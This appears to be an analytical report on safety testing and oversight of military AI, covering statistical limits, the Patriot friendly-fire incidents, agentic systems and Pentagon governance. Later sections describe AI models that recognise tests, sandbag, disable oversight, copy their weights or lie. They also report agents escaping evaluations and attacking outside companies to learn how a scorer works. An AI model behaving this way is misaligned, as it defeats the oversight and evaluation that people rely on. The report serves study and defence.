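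The third condition is a recent disaster. The Navy acted after the loss of the submarine Thresher, and Walske issued his criteria after bomber crashes at Palomares in Spain and at Thule had scattered radioactive material. The Orange Book was a response to an estimate of wasted money and a set of staged break-ins rather than to a disaster, which may be why buyers found its requirements so easy to waive. System safety is a partial exception. The Air Force had already had missile accidents by 1961, but its engineers began studying unwanted Minuteman launches before one had happened, by imagining the event and working backwards to its causes.

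## Why is complex AI hard to test for safety?

The designers of American nuclear weapons could not stage enough accidents to prove that the chance of a detonation in an accident was below one in a million, so they tested the parts separately and multiplied the probabilities of failure. Testers of complex AI have the same shortage of trials, and it is harder for them to calculate the risk this way. A neural network has no switches or barriers that engineers can test one at a time, and when several AI systems work together, testers cannot assume that they fail independently.

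### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean record, testers usually look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

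p ≈ 3/n

If a system has not failed in n trials, the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication in an operation. It gave the rule for more than 30 trials, because the approximation is less accurate with fewer.

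After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the system's failure rate is about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't rule out one failure in a hundred. For a camera that makes 1,000 identifications of hostile drones a week, that rate would mean ten mistakes a week. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

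This rule gives the three million clean trials needed to prove the one-in-a-million limit for nuclear weapons. To prove a limit of one failure in a billion hours, testers need three billion clean hours, which would take one machine about 342,000 years, or a thousand machines running day and night 342 years. Butler and Finelli worked through a similar case at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They required a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

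Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut: repairing each bug as it is found and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than one in a thousand after its sixth. At ten inputs a second, the ten-hour requirement allows about three failures in a million billion inputs. If the trend held, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Estimates for the six programs in the experiment ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

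Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the same requirement needs about 16 months of testing. Many military uses of AI are slow in this sense. A planning aid might make one recommendation a day, and a simulator could run it on thousands of test cases overnight. But someone must decide whether each recommendation was right, and Butler and Finelli warned that this checking often takes much longer than running the program.

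Engineers can also try to reduce the testing needed by running three separately built systems and using the majority output. As with the paired protections in a nuclear weapon, the benefit depends on the systems failing independently. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers can't establish independence at very low failure rates, because measuring how often two versions fail together would take as much testing as the original problem. Independence is probably even harder to establish for AI systems that share training data or a base model.

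Specialists have largely accepted these limits. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, yet recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

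A defence buyer could reasonably require an AI sentry only to outperform a human one, since nobody has tested human sentries to one error in a billion. This standard makes the number of trials manageable. If the human misidentifies 2 per cent of targets and the AI 1 per cent, roughly 2,000 trials of each would probably reveal the difference. The comparison holds only if the trials resemble the war in which both will be used.

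### Fog, updates and enemies

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials with a constant chance of failure, and military use makes both assumptions doubtful. If a drone photographs the same ten tanks thirty times each, the tester has 300 pictures but may have little more than ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the failure rate.

The chance of failure also changes with conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. Suppose a target classifier mislabels 1 per cent of images taken in clear weather and 30 per cent of those taken in fog. On a test set with 5 per cent foggy images, its error rate is about 2.5 per cent. In a campaign where half the images are foggy, the same software has an error rate of 15.5 per cent.

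A test for distribution shift therefore has to report results for each combination of conditions separately. Three kinds of weather, four of terrain, five of camouflage, and day or night make 120 combinations, and showing that the error rate is below 1 per cent in each one takes 36,000 trials without an error. Testers can run fewer trials by using combinatorial designs, which cover every pair of conditions and might need only about twenty set-ups here. These designs rely on failures arising from one or two conditions at a time, so a classifier that fails only on netted tanks in snow at night could still pass.

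Defence buyers commonly rate new equipment by Technology Readiness Levels, which run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked successfully in operations. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a vision model trained mostly on desert scenes may do well in a desert demonstration and badly in jungle. One field demonstration is therefore weaker evidence of later performance for an AI model than for a mechanical part, which tends to fail in repeatable ways.

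Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, propose five further criteria that a system would have to meet before deployment:

- alignment, meaning that its behaviour fits the commander's goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement
- justified confidence, meaning evidence of reliable performance across varied and hostile conditions
- governance, which includes accountability, version control and a way to switch the system off
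- data readiness, meaning training and test data that suit the mission
- human readiness, which covers operators' training, procedures and trust

These would catch problems that the older scale ignores, and the authors think current tools make the framework practical. But they leave the hardest choice, how much error to accept, to the people applying it. They write that a 5 per cent error rate in ideal conditions may or may not be acceptable, depending on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. Until someone sets the acceptable rate, two offices could apply the same criterion and reach opposite decisions.

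Updates also invalidate test evidence, because 300 trials without a failure are, strictly, evidence only about the version tested. With conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and repeat only the relevant tests. But retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour anywhere, including on tasks nobody meant to change. If testing takes three months and the supplier releases a new model every two, a force that adopts each release immediately will always be using a model whose tests are unfinished. The Orange Book's evaluators had the same problem, even though the products they tested were updated much less often.

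An enemy can also use adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail. For example, a pattern painted on a vehicle might make a classifier label it a bus. Suppose the classifier fails on one in a million of the images it might be given. Random testing will almost certainly miss those failures, but an opponent who finds a pattern that causes one can paint it on every vehicle, raising the failure rate in battle to nearly 100 per cent. The 3/n rule cannot bound this rate, because the enemy chooses the inputs.

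Testers respond with red-teaming, in which a skilled group plays the enemy and searches for inputs that make the system fail. They should record how much time, access and computing power the group had, because a failed attack by two people in a week is weak evidence that the system would withstand a state with a laboratory. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, has set up several programmes on the problem. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) aimed to develop defences that would work against broad classes of attack instead of a single known one. AI Quantified (AIQ) aims to find mathematical guarantees about when an AI system will perform as required. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is meant to build a red team that can attack battlefield AI under operational conditions.

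Of the three, SABER's approach is closest to what a safety standard needs in the near term, because a program office could require such a team to attack a system before it is fielded. A mathematical guarantee would be stronger, but only within its assumptions. For example, a proof that small changes in pixel brightness cannot alter a label does not cover netting or inflatable decoys.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

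The US Army's Patriot system shows how these problems combine in a real weapon. Patriot finds aircraft and missiles by radar. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify them and show them to the crew as icons on a screen. The system also sends a coded challenge that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, an exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF). Patriot was not a learning system, but it was highly automated. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it had been in service for years, and most of its crews' recent training had been for ballistic missiles.

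On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Patriot battery had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

The Tornado's IFF had failed, and the crew didn't know because a power failure had also disabled the warning light, according to a news report preserved by the AI Incident Database. They believed that friendly batteries could recognise them and began a rapid descent from 23,000 feet, about a minute's flying time from the Patriot battery. Patriot's criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were wide, as the ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) acknowledged, and a fast-descending aircraft could meet them.

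The battery was also working apart from its headquarters, an arrangement that FlightGlobal (2004) traced to the battery's communications equipment. Its operators were newly trained. According to a US Central Command account reported by FlightGlobal, they had shot down an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had less than a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in what they believed was self-defence.

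The RAF's board of inquiry found that the battery had followed its self-defence rules of engagement. Presenting the findings to Parliament, the minister Caplin (2004) stressed that no single cause was to blame. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* lists contributory factors including the classification criteria, firing doctrine, crew training, IFF procedures, aircraft routing and written orders. The IFF set was broken, but the other parts largely did what their designers and commanders had specified. This fits normal accident theory and Leveson's point that a system can fail even when its components work as specified.

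In two later incidents, one Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, and another mistakenly tracked a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot attacked the battery's radar without hurting anyone. The deployed force had 41 American and 13 coalition batteries (U.S. Army, 2004). Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the eleven targets they destroyed were friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this rate, 18 per cent of engagements, unacceptable.

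A test in which sixteen friendly jets flew past a Patriot battery would almost certainly have missed the fault. Sixteen clean engagements would rule out a failure rate as high as 18 per cent, but that figure is a share of engagements. Crews watched coalition aircraft throughout the campaign and fired on two, so the chance of firing on any one friendly aircraft was far smaller. To provoke the failure, testers would have had to combine friendly traffic, a dead IFF set, a steep descent, a cut-off battery and an inexperienced crew in one trial. Each condition was foreseeable, but test plans leave out combinations of this kind.

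Distribution shift can affect crews as well as software. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that for twelve years it had trained Patriot control officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied".

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and rated it a substantial success against missiles. According to SpaceNews, the board also found that the batteries had too much autonomy, that their identification systems performed poorly, and that they could not combine their radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled the deficiency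 had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. So at least part of the danger was known, and a better test might only have documented it again. The Army changed Patriot's hardware, software and tactics after the deaths.

### When operators trust the machine too much

Human operators oversaw the Patriot system but didn't stop its error. One likely reason is what human factors researchers call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. But the crew had fifty tracks to handle and less than a minute, so they could hardly have investigated the label on the screen, and it would be unfair to blame the shootdown on credulity alone. Human operators add little protection against a wrong recommendation when they can't check it.

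Making an AI system more accurate can make its operator worse at catching its errors. Suppose a system errs once in 100 decisions and its operator catches nine in ten of those errors, so one decision in 1,000 goes wrong. Engineers then make the system ten times more accurate, but the operator gets used to agreeing with it and catches only half of its errors. One decision in 2,000 now goes wrong, so a tenfold improvement in the system has only halved the rate of wrong decisions.

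To measure over-trust, evaluators have to test the crew and machine together. They can seat ordinary operators, not the developers' best ones, at real consoles for a full shift and insert wrong recommendations without warning. They then measure how many the operators reject and how long they take to do so. The errors must be rare, because operators who expect one every few minutes will be more alert than they would be in service. That makes the test slow, and the 3/n rule applies again.

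### Language models and agents

Patriot's designers could say what a correct classification was, but when a language model advises a staff, testers may disagree about the right answer. To avoid this problem, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions in *ARMOR 2025*. They took rules from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. They used three families of commercial models to turn the rules into questions, and people checked that each answer marked correct followed from its source. The researchers then tested 21 models on the resulting 519 questions, which fall into twelve categories.

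Johns and colleagues report scores from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Even the stronger models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning in operations. A few models refused up to 1.7 per cent of the questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered filters against violence. The researchers count every refusal as a failure. That makes sense for an officer who needs an answer about lawful force, but a model that declines when it is unsure may be safer than one that guesses.

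The ARMOR benchmark is mainly useful for screening out models that don't know the rules. One sample question is about how an ethics official should answer a query on a senior officer's financial disclosure, which matters to the Pentagon but has little bearing on accidents in combat. Many of the models tested were small or already old by 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Even if a model answered all 519 questions correctly, the upper bound on its error rate would still be about 0.6 per cent, and only for questions of this kind. Johns and colleagues suggest that procurement officers use ARMOR as a gate, but warn that it omits long-term planning, deception and uncertain sensor data, and that a high score does not show readiness for autonomous use.

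AI agents are harder to test than models that answer questions because they pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and often keep a memory of earlier work. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" of the system. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how much confidence such testing could justify.

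They collected 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices from them. They also interviewed a dozen specialists. For each practice they worked out what it takes for granted about the system under test, and arrived at eight assumptions:

| Assumption behind established tests | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort relevant behaviour into classes | It builds new actions from its tools as it goes |
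| Testers can specify the inputs | It decides which sources to query |
| Its set of connections is fixed | It can gain tools and partner agents after certification |
| Repeated trials are comparable | Small differences early on grow over many steps |
| Evidence stays valid until a declared change | Its memory changes its behaviour with no new version |
| The objective is fixed | It reorders priorities as events unfold |
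| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents pass each other free text that nobody specified |
| An operator can supervise it | It may act too fast, or change too much, for an operator to follow |

One of their scenarios shows why the first row matters. A system that allocates forces proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It then proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who groups similar actions and samples one from each group might treat both moves as "reassign a unit" and check only the harmless one.

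In another scenario, one agent plans a campaign using the work of three others, which separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each of the three plans is sound on its own, but they assume different positions for the same forces. The agents would pass individual tests, and the fault would appear only when the planning agent combined their work. The natural remedy is to test all the agents together, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each added agent, and results may vary so much between runs that testers can't see the effect they want to measure.

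A system can also be insecure even if each model in it seems secure when tested alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs less than 3 per cent of the time from either of two models alone, but 43 per cent of the time by combining them. The experiment concerned misuse rather than military command, but certifying each model separately would have missed the risk of combining them.

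Suitable tests exist for some of these problems, at least as prototypes. Evaluators can run the same task many times from the same starting state to see how much the results vary. They can plant a known error in one agent's message and track how far it spreads. They can also grade the path an agent took as well as its final answer, so that a good plan reached through an unauthorised database still counts as a failure. Some researchers use a second model to judge the path, but in one study cited by Richard and colleagues, altering an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the judge's false positives by up to 90 per cent.

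Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim that an agentic command system is safe, though it could support narrower ones as the methods mature. A force might claim, for example, that a system will stay within a stated role and that its results vary within a stated range. It would also have to keep testing after fielding and set an expiry date for the evidence. The paper has considerable limits. Richard and colleagues infer the weaknesses from descriptions of tests and agents, test no systems themselves, and set aside the question of supervision. Classified programmes may also have solved some of the problems. But it is hard to dispute the paper's central argument that if an agent's memory has changed since certification, a force that relies on the certificate needs some reason to think the change doesn't matter.

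### Models that recognise a test

All the methods so far assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in service, but a capable model may be able to tell the two apart. Test scenarios often look artificial, with tidy data, invented names and an easy opportunity to misbehave, and a model that picks up these cues may behave better than it would elsewhere. It may also deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In either case, the 3/n bound applies only to the model's behaviour in tests.

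Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, propose what defence testers should measure. They work from the evaluation experience of Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models and so has an interest in more such testing. They accept that no existing test can positively show that a model is reliable. Instead they suggest something like a background check, in which evaluators look for evidence against it. Their minimum list has eight behaviours:

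- disabling oversight
- copying its own weights elsewhere
- sandbagging
- sabotage
- secretly reporting information to outsiders
- gaming the measure of success
- gaining access to restricted tools
- lying

Agencies would add control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards around a model would hold if the model tried to evade them. They would write down the results they expect before testing begins, so that nobody can relax the standard after seeing the scores. Evaluators would test first in a controlled developmental setting, then repeat the tests in realistic operational conditions, starting with unclassified information and few permissions and increasing the risk gradually. If a result was worrying, the model would go back to the developmental stage.

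Repeating the tests in realistic conditions is the most useful part of the proposal for detecting a model that recognises tests. Evaluators can give the model the same task in an obvious test and in a setting that closely resembles ordinary work, then compare the results. A large gap is a warning, but a small one is only mildly reassuring because the model may have recognised both settings as tests.

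Realism also makes tests more dangerous, because a realistic test range needs working tools and networks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A military test range for such agents is therefore itself a hazard and needs a hazard analysis before anyone switches the agents on.

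### Proofs and runtime limits

If testing can't cover enough cases, engineers can try formal verification, which means proving that a system has some property in every case. Johnson and Butler warned in *Design for Validation* that this is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit formal methods. Large neural networks, which engineers train for performance rather than ease of proof, seldom meet that condition. Engineers can prove some properties of smaller networks, such as that a limited change in the input won't change the output. But they can't prove that a network recognises tanks, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a tank looks like.

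A more practical approach is to leave the AI unverified and have a simpler program check each action it proposes against fixed rules, blocking any that break them. The program might stop an armed drone from releasing a weapon outside a marked area, or an agent from sending an order without an officer's electronic approval. Engineers have a realistic chance of verifying the checker because it is small and its rules are exact, and the proof remains useful when the AI changes. Richard and colleagues consider such limits one of the better ways to recover some confidence in agents, though researchers have tried them in only a narrow range of conditions.

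Runtime limits work only for rules that someone has thought of and can state exactly. "Do not move a screening unit without the commander's approval" would have caught the bad proposal in the force-allocation scenario. "Do not endanger the main attack" would be much harder to enforce, because checking it would require an understanding of the battle. Runtime checks also depend on their inputs. A rule against firing on any aircraft that gives the correct IFF reply would not have saved the Tornado, because its IFF was not working.

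A limit also works only if the system has a safe state to fall back on. A delivery robot can usually stop, but holding fire is not always safe for an air-defence battery. If the Patriot battery had needed its headquarters' permission to fire, the Tornado would probably have landed. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have let the missile destroy the battery's radar and kill some of its crew.

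## Which Pentagon bodies are responsible for AI safety?

The Pentagon has no single office that both sets safety requirements for all its AI and can stop a system that fails them. Its central AI office writes policy and guidance. The armed services and defence agencies, known as components, apply that guidance to the systems they build or buy. A separate office oversees realistic testing of major weapons, and Congress oversees all these bodies through its auditors and annual defence acts.

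### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

The Deputy Secretary of Defense created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018, mainly to get useful AI into service faster. Defense Department components had to coordinate with it on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year. That let the JAIC see the larger projects, but it couldn't veto them. It first reported to the chief information officer. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, Congress made it report to the deputy secretary instead and gave it limited power to buy AI itself.

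The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was responsible for putting the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI into practice, and purchasing was its best means of doing so. An information sheet from its successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, describes how the JAIC asked outside specialists in 2021 for tools and services through Tradewind, its channel for buying AI. The JAIC was also looking for places in the purchasing process to add reviews. Those reviews would have covered only AI bought through Tradewind, so a military service could have avoided them by buying a target classifier under its own contract.

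The JAIC also tried to lead by example abroad. In September 2020 it convened the AI Partnership for Defense, which aims to promote responsible design and use of AI and grew to include 16 other nations. The JAIC could persuade these partners but had no authority over them.

In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued a memorandum on what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. MilitarySpot quotes her as writing that behaviour, processes and outcomes should reflect the department's commitment to its ethical principles. The memorandum had six tenets:

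- governance, meaning structures and processes for oversight and accountability
- warfighter trust, which covers training, testing and real-time monitoring
- a product and acquisition life cycle that manages risk from design through to use
- requirements validation, so that the formal requirements for a system include responsible AI
- an ecosystem of cooperation with industry, universities and allies
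- a workforce that understands responsible AI

The fourth tenet may matter most for safety. In Pentagon purchasing, a requirement is a formal statement of what a system must do, and both builders and testers work from it. If the requirements for a drone's classifier set a detection range but don't limit how often it may mistake a bus for a tank, a contractor can meet them with a product that often makes that mistake.

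But the tenets did not oblige anyone to write such a limit. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ, Alissa Czyz, who directed a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of the subject, points out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. An instruction assigns duties that components must carry out. Czyz calls the tenets something the department has "signaled that should be implemented".

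### The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office

The Pentagon set up the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) through a memorandum of December 2021 and closed the JAIC in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes the aim as an "empowered" chief who would be the department's senior official for strengthening and integrating data, AI and digital solutions. The new office also supervised the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists. It had less control over data, because the chief data officer was to work in line with the CDAO but by statute still had to report through the chief information officer.

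GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the audit that Czyz directed, reports that the CDAO's charter gives it primary policy oversight of how the department develops and deploys AI. The CDAO is also the lead office for the ethical principles and responsible AI. It writes the guidance, but the components must find the people and money to carry it out. CDAO officials call this a federated approach. It has some merit, since an office in Washington can't know what error rate a submarine crew will tolerate in a sonar classifier, but it also lets a component with other priorities leave the work undone.

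The main plan for this work is the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022, which broke the six tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first lines of effort completed called for components to name or hire people to lead on responsible AI.

The Pathway also justifies the whole effort on the grounds that trust overcomes hesitancy and so speeds adoption. This is persuasive where troops refuse to use a tool that keeps failing, but much less so where they trust a tool too much, as operators of automated systems tend to do, because they can then adopt it quickly while the danger remains.

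In November 2023 the CDAO published a toolkit to help any project that involves AI apply the principles. It marks certain checkpoints as gates, but the guide to DoD's *Responsible AI Toolkit* explains that some projects will need to define these more concretely by choosing their own measures, thresholds and other criteria. If a team is building software to find mines in sonar images, for example, the toolkit can prompt it to set a limit on missed mines, but the team decides whether that limit is one in fifty or one in a thousand. According to the guide, later versions would add advice on benchmarks and test metrics, and a tool to record who is accountable for setting each gate and passing it. The CDAO also published frameworks for testing AI models and for testing people and AI together, which, like the toolkit, are only advisory.

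The CDAO was slower with policy that would bind components. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* AI services and governance found the office overdue on a plan for carrying out the 2023 AI adoption strategy and on a department-wide AI policy. The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it showed that it had since finished the plan, and the DoD Office of Inspector General closed that item. The policy matters more for safety, because an adoption plan sets no limits on AI.

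Within the CDAO, responsible AI falls mainly to one division. Officials say it builds trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and also removes policy and regulatory barriers. These tasks can conflict, and the Navy's SUBSAFE programme gives such tasks to separate offices, but in the CDAO the same few people must resolve any conflict themselves. Two other branches contribute, one of which uses what officials call policy sandboxes, where agencies compare an AI use with existing policy to find gaps and problems with safety or performance. The other plans to collect lessons from across the department.

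### One step down, and a new name

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, so its chief no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. Some analysts warned that this could sideline AI work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting second-in-command, replied that the move let the office deliver AI much faster.

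Mapes may be right about speed, but a safety office also needs to be able to say no to people more senior than itself. If the CDAO objects to an Army system, it now has to persuade an under secretary before the objection reaches anyone with authority over both the Army and the research office. That under secretary is also responsible for getting new technology developed. The formal duties stayed much the same. GAO found that as of January 2026, the department's guidance still assigned responsible AI to the CDAO and the components.

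The meaning of "responsible AI" changed more. Under the January 2026 AI strategy, it means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and the CDAO must bring existing guidance into line with the strategy. The CDAO's *Organization* page gave its mission as accelerating adoption and divided this into "advancing deterrence" and "beating bureaucracy", with no mention of safety in either part.

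On 13 November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. According to Marine Corps guidance reported in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies and does not change the rules on responsible use. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programmes and partnerships continue.

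The new website of the Pentagon's frontier AI organization has had more effect than its new name. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that the leadership page had shrunk to two people, the chief, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence. An anonymous source told Vincent that the officer appointed to the post no longer held it and that several other senior jobs were empty. People inside the department may well know who is responsible, but system safety relies on a named official to accept whatever risk remains, and outsiders can't hold that official to account without the name.

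### The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the people who buy weapons to judge them. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and separately to Congress. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a system under conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage. The armed services run most of these tests, but the director approves the plans for major programmes, watches the tests, and reports on whether they were adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat.

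This gives the director a power that the CDAO lacks. By law, a major weapon programme can't go beyond a limited first run of production until it has completed its initial operational test, and that test can't begin until the director approves the test plan. If the Navy wanted to put a ship-recognition model into a new missile and test it only in clear weather, the CDAO could point to its guidance, but the director could reject the plan. After the test, however, the director can only report the results. Even if the results showed that the missile confuses ferries with frigates in fog, the secretary could still buy it, although Congress would receive the same report.

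The law fits ships and missiles better than software. A chatbot that the Pentagon buys as a commercial service may never become a major programme, and a model that changes every two months has no obvious point at which limited production ends. The director can put smaller programmes under oversight, but overseeing each one takes staff. The office anticipated the problem and in December 2024 issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

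Less than six months later, Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half. His May 2025 memorandum limited it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, down from 94 people, and ended its contractor support. He cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work that no statute required and that slowed the fielding of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

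Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and said that so small a staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes. There is some case for the cut, since the services have their own testers and two layers of review can duplicate work. But the services also want the weapons, and the director's office exists because their judgement of their own programmes is not independent. Operational tests of AI also need more expert attention than most, because fog, updates and adversaries make a clean record hard to interpret. An office of 46 can still sign every plan the law requires it to, but it will probably have less time to notice when a plan leaves out conditions such as fog.

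### The October 2026 audit

GAO published its audit of responsible AI on 14 October 2026, two years after starting work at the request of a Senate committee. The audit drew on documents, interviews and a survey of ten components, each of which answered for one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

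The audit's firmest findings concern the CDAO, whose own records showed that 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were incomplete as of April 2026, almost four years after the plan appeared. As of February, the office had filled three of the ten posts that a 2023 memorandum had authorised for responsible AI, one of them for an ethicist. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office reorganised after its move. Military Times reports that the shortage had kept the CDAO from taking further steps it had identified.

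The count of 29 doesn't measure how much of the important work is done, because naming an official counts for as much as building a way to monitor fielded systems. The 35 finished efforts could include most of the important ones or very few. The low staffing is harder to excuse. Three people were supporting responsible AI across a department that had reported 378 uses of AI, and CDAO officials believed the true number of uses was higher.

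GAO also found that the Responsible AI Working Council, where components had discussed their problems since 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said the staff who organised it were busy with a toolkit for generative AI and government-wide risk-management material. Officials from four components had problems during the gap that they thought the council could have eased. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their share of the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other components were doing while it set up its own oversight.

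The survey asked about practice on each project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fullest set of answers:

| Subject of the question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Requirements in line with the six tenets | 4 said that none of the project's requirements were |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it; 3 did not know |
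| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |
| The governance tenet | All 10 had taken at least one step |
| An oversight body set out in guidance | 9 had one or had begun to set one up |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | 7 had taken steps |

Components had done better at creating committees than at changing what engineers must build. All ten could cite some step on governance, but the requirements for four projects did not include the tenets at all, so a tester working from those requirements would have had no reason to check for the tenets.

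KJZZ reported that six of the ten officials had identified risks in operational use. Finding hazards is an early step in any system safety programme, and every system that can kill someone has some, so the four offices that had identified none may be more worrying than the six that had, unless their projects had barely started. Czyz said that some of the projects were at an early stage, which might also explain why three officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor the results.

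Bot Mutiny reports two written answers that describe obstacles no committee can remove. The Marine Corps could not use the responsible AI tools in its classified environment, where it presumably does some of its most dangerous work. The Air Force found that companies disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. A team can't confirm that training data suited a mission if the supplier won't describe it.

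### What ten cases can show

GAO warned that its results don't generalise to the rest of the department. If it had drawn its ten projects at random and four had no requirements in line with the tenets, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 12 to 74 per cent, or roughly 46 to 279 of the 378 projects. The actual sample wasn't random, so even this range is more precise than the survey can justify.

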